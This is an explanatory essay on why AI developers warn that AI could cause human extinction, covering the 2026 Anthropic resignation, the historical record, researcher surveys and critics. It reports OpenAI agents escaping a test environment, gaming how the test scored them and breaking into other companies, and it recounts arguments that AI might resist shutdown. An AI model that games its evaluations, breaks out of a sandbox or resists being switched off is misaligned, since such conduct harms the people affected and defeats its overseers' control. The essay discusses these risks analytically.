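# Why AI developers say they fear AI, and whether they are the right people to build it

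## Who among AI's makers has warned about it, and what do they fear?

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everybody, and most of them go on building it. The warnings have come from chief executives, research scientists, university professors and people who resigned from AI companies over the danger. They date back to the 1950s, long before companies sold chatbots. Some outsiders doubt that the speakers mean what they say, and others ask why people who do mean it should be in charge of the technology.

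The dispute reached its largest audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text before its makers shape its behaviour. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he also wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private.

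Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure of the race, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he even said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to the theory on which the company runs. In his thread, most of which NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces, he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, and that they believe they must get there first because no one else will act responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. He urged researchers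 still in the labs to call for different conditions, and he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within a day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve it. The Next Web adds that the figure was his personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. By giving a number, Hubinger shows how seriously he takes the danger and lets others say precisely how much they disagree.

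Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that he wrote in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is an insider's impression rather than a tally. He said the companies carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing developers who would misuse the technology or build it less safely. The Argentine newspaper Río Negro reports more of the thread in *Otro trabajador de Anthropic alertó sobre el descontrol de la IA*. Marks wrote that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they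 would like, and that AIs often behave very badly. Existing methods nudge them towards better behaviour, but none aligns them robustly. According to the newspaper's summary, he said the companies plan to get today's AIs good at the theory of alignment, which amounts to hoping that AI will help to solve the problem it poses.

Other staff joined in over the following days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. One Anthropic employee told a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

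Coxon's argument was not new, but it reached a much larger audience. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar one, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts much of the difference down to timing, since American opinion had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right. The agreement of colleagues who are still paid by Anthropic is better evidence, at least of what people there believe.

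### What they are afraid of

These posts rely on a few terms. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An AI developer is anyone who builds AI systems or runs a company that does, so the term covers both junior engineers and chief executives. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when they cannot check its work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hubinger and Coxon expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

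Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. Many speakers, including Marks, also count outcomes that are "similarly bad", and surveys often add permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive, so the figures are hard to compare. Nolan sets Hubinger's figure beside a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers typically answered 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but their estimates included disempowerment and had no ten-year limit.

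The argument behind the September posts goes roughly as follows. Developers train a model and then find out what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. So far the failures have been survivable. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN the worst current models can do is hack into something and perhaps damage a lot of infrastructure, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. Hubinger also described the risk from present models as low. But if AI systems take over AI research, their successors might quickly become able to outsmart people, before anyone has a reliable way to align them. No company expects to prevent this by stopping, since a rival would carry on. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time".

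The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks this makes something ordinary seem mysterious. An AI agent, he says, is a conventional program that sends a language model a description of its goal and current state, carries out the action the model returns, and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents, and nobody worries about those going rogue. As far as he can tell, the agents that hacked outside companies over the summer were a special kind. They had hacking tools and a model without its usual guardrails, and they ran for days with few limits on their actions and no human watching. Newport's remedy is to stop making that kind of agent more powerful.

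Newport misreads Hubinger when he supposes that Hubinger "is likely referring to" the summer's agents. Hubinger had written that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Newport also says he does not believe that agents of this design can become superintelligent on their own, and this objection does address Hubinger's argument. Many researchers agree with him, and some of them put the risk of extinction at effectively zero for that reason.

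Loss of control, the fear raised in September 2026, is one of several that AI developers voice. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein listed his top fears in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023). They were targeted manipulation, autonomous weapons, massive job loss, surveillance, the failure of social institutions, extreme concentration of power and, last, loss of human control. He still expected AI to do far more good than harm. Most of the fears that developers voice fall into four groups, which differ in what has to go wrong.

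- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people cannot stop it. This is a failure of alignment.
- Misuse: the system does what its user tells it, and the user wants to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Better alignment to the user's wishes would not help here.
- Concentrated power: a government or a company uses AI that works perfectly well to dominate everybody else.
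- Lost jobs: nobody need intend any harm, and the system need not malfunction.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in the summer of 2026 that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). His co-founder Jack Clark worries about jobs. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Clark said he half expects economic growth far above trend alongside a jump in unemployment normally seen only in a recession, and he thinks no government is ready for it.

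These fears can justify different conduct. A developer who mainly fears loss of control has reason to want everyone to go slower, while one who mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build advanced AI first has reason to go faster, or at least not to slow down alone. Coxon saw the second fear inside Anthropic, in what he said "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. Whether a developer's behaviour contradicts his warnings therefore depends on which danger he has in mind.

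### Who is speaking

An AI company's executive, a current researcher, a researcher who has quit and a professor can all give the same warning about extinction while having different things at stake.

Executives have the most money at stake. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI is preparing its own offering at a reported $1 trillion or more. A frightening statement might put investors off, or it might persuade them that the product is very powerful. Executives can also change what their companies do, so listeners can compare their words with their actions in a way they can't with a professor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*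 (2026). In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the improvement of its models, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Each of these offers is explicitly or implicitly conditional on the others slowing down too.

Staff who speak out risk their careers and any shares they have not yet received, which is presumably why Marks stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times that people in the industry had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme. But staff can gain from speaking out too, since a safety researcher who convinces people that alignment is unsolved strengthens the case for his own department. Staff also know things outsiders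 do not, because they work with models the public has not yet seen.

Former staff can speak more freely, and some have given up money to do so. Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay six months before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), so he left with none, and he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Economists would call this a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not make the same sacrifice. The signal is weakened by the shares he still holds in OpenAI. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that his former bosses believe it.

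Academics usually don't own shares in a frontier lab or answer to a manager there, but they may have research grants and reputations tied to one view or the other. They mostly see the models when everyone else does. Open disbelief is also easiest to find among academics, including Newport, who says he has no formal connection to Silicon Valley.

People move between these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, was for years both a professor in Toronto and a Google employee. Amodei has been an academic scientist, an employee at other AI companies and the head of his own. Much of what such people said before they ran companies survives, and it is useful evidence.

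### The record, 1951 to July 2026

In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, who had designed one of the first electronic computers, predicted that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not call for any action in response.

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that a learning machine may act too fast for its operators to interfere, so they should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. This is essentially what is now called the alignment problem. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that year. He objected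 that machines have no will of their own and produce only what follows from the instructions people give them.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed the idea of recursive self-improvement in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than they can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good still wanted it built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Today's developers puzzle people by combining the same fear of the machine with the same conviction that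 it must come soon.

Among the people who now run AI companies, the record of concern begins in 2013. In October of that year Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, joined a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The discussion was among people who already took the subject seriously, and its date matters because Amodei had not yet worked for an AI company. Elon Musk gave a public warning in October 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to summoning a demon. He asked for regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. In February 2015 Altman, then head of a firm that funds start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably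 the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post a few days later, he called on governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would slow down the bad actors and speed up the good ones. That December, Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the individual warnings turned into collective ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field, signed, as did more than 30,000 other people eventually. Musk signed in the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. The chief executives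 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no pause followed.

Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away but had shortened his estimate. He has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He talked about bad actors and lost jobs as well as machines that escape control, and he thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it.

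Later the same month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the executives did sign: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and publicly said he thought such fears were misplaced. The statement did not call on anyone in particular to act, and signing it placed no immediate burden on the labs. The pause, which their leaders had not backed, would have delayed the labs' work by six months.

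"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies. It asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research at the leading companies. The signers wanted to make a slowdown possible, arguing that competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

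All the signers worked at companies that build frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signers at the launch, and a copy of that day's list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 had withheld their names. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Clark and other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count by company, made on the first evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn. In that count, 546 of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 staff had signed (nearly 10 per cent), compared with 350 of about 10,500 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 of about 10,200 at Google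 DeepMind (just under 2 per cent).

About 4 per cent of the staff of these three companies had signed, with senior researchers heavily over-represented. That fits Marks's remark about seniority, although it may only mean that the organisers approached well-known people first. Signing did not necessarily mean fearing extinction, a word that does not appear in the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he sees a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Another OpenAI signer wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". thezvi thinks the organisers left the dangers vague on purpose and were right to, because plainer wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of their test environments today or machines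 replacing humanity in the future, so readers and signers could each choose the meaning they preferred.

### What people conclude from it

Some people think the warnings are insincere. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the dominant firms. The journalists at Axios were not persuaded, because they had talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly spooked. Earlier warnings also count against the simplest form of this charge. Turing and Wiener had no AI companies to promote, and Amodei and Altman were both discussing the danger before either had one. But this history does not establish why a chief executive repeats the warning in the months before his company sells shares to the public.

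Another conclusion is that the speakers should be believed and that they are unfit for the job. The main evidence is Hubinger's admission that there is no plan, along with the break-outs of July. Soares compares AI to a bridge. He says some experts think advanced AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation and others think 90 per cent or more, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to proceed but less useful for judging competence, because the engineer who reports the crack may be the best one on the site. Someone who wants to replace the present developers with abler people has to say who they are, and if nobody alive knows how to align a superintelligence, the objection is really to building one.

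The remaining conclusion is that the developers are acting wrongly. Newport says they are building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction and have declared that they have "no interest in stopping". Neither Hubinger nor Marks declared this in the posts he quotes. Still, his accusation does not depend on the fear being justified, and Newport himself doubts that superintelligence will come from agents of this kind. Someone who believes he is helping to create a one-in-ten risk of killing everybody, and continues anyway, is reckless by his own standards even if the true risk is zero.

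A developer who privately thinks the danger is nonsense may be a liar, but he is not knowingly gambling with anyone's life. The accusation of gambling is therefore hard to reconcile with the charge of salesmanship, though angry critics often make both at once. The Next Web describes what others call hypocrisy as a trap, because everyone involved appears to believe in the risk and nobody believes that stopping alone would reduce it. That defence is only as strong as the belief that someone worse would replace a developer who stopped.

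## How many AI researchers share the fear?

Coxon, Hubinger and the colleagues who joined them in September 2026 all chose to speak, so their posts are weak evidence of how common their fear is. Surveys are better evidence because they also reach people who had not planned to speak. Most of the figures journalists quote come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. In the latest round, about half of those who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Critics dispute the wording of the questions and whether the people who answer are representative of AI researchers.

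### The AI Impacts surveys

The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided a total probability of 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5 per cent for the worst outcome and 20 per cent for the best.

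In 2022 AI Impacts received 738 replies from people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The median probability they gave the worst outcome was again 5 per cent, but 48 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. AI Impacts also tried two new questions explicitly about extinction, though only about 150 people answered each.

The largest survey took place in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited more than 20,000 people who had published during the previous year at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent. Respondents got the old question about long-run effects and one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing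 human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a limit of 100 years to the basic version.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
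| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent, and the mean is 16.2 per cent. If the highest answer were 40 instead of 80, the mean would drop to 11.8 per cent and the median would stay the same. A journalist could accurately report that these researchers put the risk at 5 per cent, that they put it at 16 per cent, or that four of the nine put it at 10 per cent or more. In the real survey, the share who gave at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 per cent on the question about long-run effects to 51 per cent on the one about losing control.

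People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median and mean probability than those asked the basic question, about extinction from AI by any route. That doesn't quite make sense, because the first outcome is included in the second. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and with groups this large, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Presumably the wording brought a particular story to mind, which made the outcome seem likelier, so anyone comparing two surveys should check that they asked the same thing.

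In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. About 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38 per cent chose faster progress. There was more agreement on safety research, which 70 per cent wanted society to give a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68 per cent in a separate survey and gives the 2016 figure as 47 per cent.

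AI Impacts ran its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. AI Impacts kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the basic extinction question was a 10 per cent chance, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

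Opinion probably changed only slightly, although the median doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 per cent. Few people answer such a question with 7 or 8 per cent, so the median jumps straight from 5 to 10 once more than half say 10 or more. The mean rose by only two points. The response rate had also fallen by a third, so part of the rise may be due to a change in who replied.

Researchers have changed their minds much more about timing. In 2016 they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. Their estimates of extinction risk rose only slightly over the same period, which is a little strange because an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment. Perhaps many respondents don't think the danger depends on preparation, or perhaps they answer each question separately without comparing their answers.

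### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked a different kind of question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named an existential risk, which seems to contradict the evidence above. They concluded that AI researchers are much more "normal" than their public image, and that their worries resemble those of the general public.

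Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting, reading thousands of the replies and assigning them to categories by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists the results for 3,718 answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4 per cent, behind hype.

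The 3 per cent figure somewhat understates how many people fear losing control of AI, because "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) were separate categories. Even so, the three together come to 8.4 per cent at most. Some of the people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, but Karanam notes that few described a specific use.

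But respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation in the 2040s may still worry most about fraud or unemployment, which are nearer and more certain. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns when it asked about them separately. In its 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Intelligibberish's headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) therefore overstates the finding, which is that only 3 per cent worry about it most. The survey behind it is still good evidence that Coxon and Hubinger are unusual in how highly they rank extinction among their worries, even if their estimates of its probability are fairly common.

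Opinion may have shifted since the summer of 2026, but the evidence is thin. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half nevertheless expected AI's long-term effect to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In each of AI Impacts' last two surveys, only about a third preferred slower progress. But the questions differ, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten points.

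### The dispute over method

The main public criticism of the 2023 survey was Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One objection was that asking researchers for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The article also noted the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. Critics of the movement say it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

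Grace and colleagues cite some of the best evidence for the worry about framing, an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the experimenters asked, roughly the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million. People gave far lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them from so large an effect, but do not claim it protects them completely. Some researchers who answered 5 per cent may simply have meant that the outcome was unlikely but that they wouldn't rule it out.

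AI Impacts replied to its critics in a 2025 *FAQ*. It said that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the four wordings gave similar results, with a median of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other. This is a good answer to the criticism that the finding depends on one badly worded question. It is a weaker answer to the objection in Scientific American, because all four wordings mention extinction and may push respondents in the same direction.

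In 2023, 85 per cent of the researchers invited did not reply. Grace and colleagues say that this is within the usual range for a large survey of experts, but a usual response rate can still produce a biased sample. If 45 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and non-respondents were only half as likely to do so, the share among everyone invited would be about 26 per cent. For that share to fall below 10 per cent, fewer than 4 per cent of non-respondents could hold that view, less than a tenth of the rate among respondents. Such a large gap is hard to believe between people who publish at the same conferences. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk, but weak evidence that half do.

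It isn't clear whether this bias raises or lowers the surveys' estimates of risk. Worried people may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The audience at a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI was an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event began, they gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' basic question, far above the figure for the researchers surveyed in 2023.

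The links with effective altruism are a reason to read AI Impacts' published questions closely, but they are not evidence that respondents gave false answers. A group with no such links could check the results by putting the same question to a fresh sample. O'Donovan and colleagues had a fresh sample, but they avoided asking for probabilities because they think such questions mask the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views. Even a larger sample would not show whether anyone's probability for an unprecedented event deserves trust.

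### The researchers who are not afraid

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to arguments for and against them. The experts fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal.

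The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates. Safety researchers may take this as a sign that the sceptics haven't done the reading, but it could equally mean that people who are already frightened read more about the risks. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

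Yann LeCun knows the idea of instrumental convergence well, having argued about it in public for years, and thinks it a poor reason for fear. The first of his three arguments is that making today's language models, which learn to predict text, bigger will not produce human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot really plan. When Jan Leike wrote in his resignation post that work on controlling AI smarter than people was urgent, LeCun replied that somebody should first have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike's demand to asking in 1925 how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

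LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), that people wrongly connect intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank and mates. A machine did not evolve that way, so it would want power only if somebody gave it that desire.

Third, LeCun proposes building systems that choose their actions by searching for those that best satisfy a set of objectives, some of which the designers fix permanently as guardrails. Such a machine could do only what its objectives permit. Engineers would start with machines too weak to do much harm and improve the guardrails through trial and error, the way they made jet engines reliable.

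Stuart Russell objected to the argument about motives in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He said a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that this could happen only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. So the two men disagree mainly about engineering. LeCun expects designers to find bad objectives while the machines are still weak, whereas Russell thinks a mistake may survive until the machine is strong enough to resist correction.

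The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives Russell some support. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They had no inherited wish to dominate, but pursuing a score was enough to lead them to break into a company. The attack also makes the comparison with a house cat look dated. But LeCun never recommended building agents out of language models, and he can fairly say that the attack shows what is wrong with them. Nobody has yet shown that his own design would work at a comparable level of ability, or that its fixed guardrails would capture what their designers intended. He also now has a commercial stake in the question, since he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops this design.

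Two other sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will spread slowly, because organisations take decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. That would leave time to restrict and monitor the systems, as people do with other dangerous machinery. Their argument is strongest for AI that has effects only after businesses adopt it, and weaker for recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside one company before any customer changed its way of working.

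Many researchers share some of this scepticism. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent of respondents said to a large extent or almost entirely. Respondents also rated taking actions to attain power as the least likely of eleven traits that advanced AI systems might have in 2043. That trait is central to most arguments that AI could wipe people out.

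### Do AI companies' staff worry more than academics?

None of these surveys can test Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic and its rivals. Apparently no one has published a survey that asks a frontier lab's staff about extinction. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably under-represents researchers at these companies, because they publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. Karanam found that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia, which counts slightly against the idea that commercial work makes people more fearful. But "industry" includes thousands of firms that don't train anything like a frontier model.

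Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, filmed interviews with 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had released 12 of them by early October 2026. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, a figure he calls absurdly high. Irving's estimate is far above the highest median in any AI Impacts survey, and Nanda's minimum is level with it. But Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented.

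Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for internal use. If the 17 are right, the gap between what staff and academics can see will grow.

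Lab staff could turn out to be more frightened than professors because they have learned something from models that outsiders have not seen. They may also have been frightened before they arrived, and taken the job because they already believed that AI would become extremely powerful. Such a selection effect can be large. In *existential risk from ai survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, mostly specialists in AI risk, the staff of MIRI gave much higher estimates of the risk than everybody else, although MIRI trains no frontier models and its staff had no special access to any. An anonymous survey of lab staff could help to separate the two explanations by asking when people joined, what they believed then and what they believe now.

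## Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Unlike a professor who answers a survey about extinction, an executive who gives the same warning on television has something to sell. Customers and investors are also listening, and they may think a machine powerful enough to end the world is worth paying for. Critics have called these warnings a sales pitch since the first months of ChatGPT, and several did so again after Coxon resigned.

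The idea is more plausible than it sounds. Outsiders can't easily judge how powerful an unreleased model is, and they discount a seller's boasts. They are more likely to believe a warning, since people don't usually criticize their own products, so an engineer's fear may persuade an investor who would dismiss a brochure. The fear also gives a selfish investor little reason to stay away. Suppose extinction has probability p, and that if people survive, AI shares will be worth V and some other investment W. The investor compares (1 − p)V with (1 − p)W. Extinction would wipe out either investment, so the (1 − p) cancels out, while a warning that makes AI sound powerful raises the investor's estimate of V. The calculation assumes that no government responds to the warning by restricting the business.

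### How the charge developed

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave this its usual name, criti-hype, in a 2021 essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and presents them as dangers instead of asking whether the product works. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about his essay, applied the criticism to people with something to sell.

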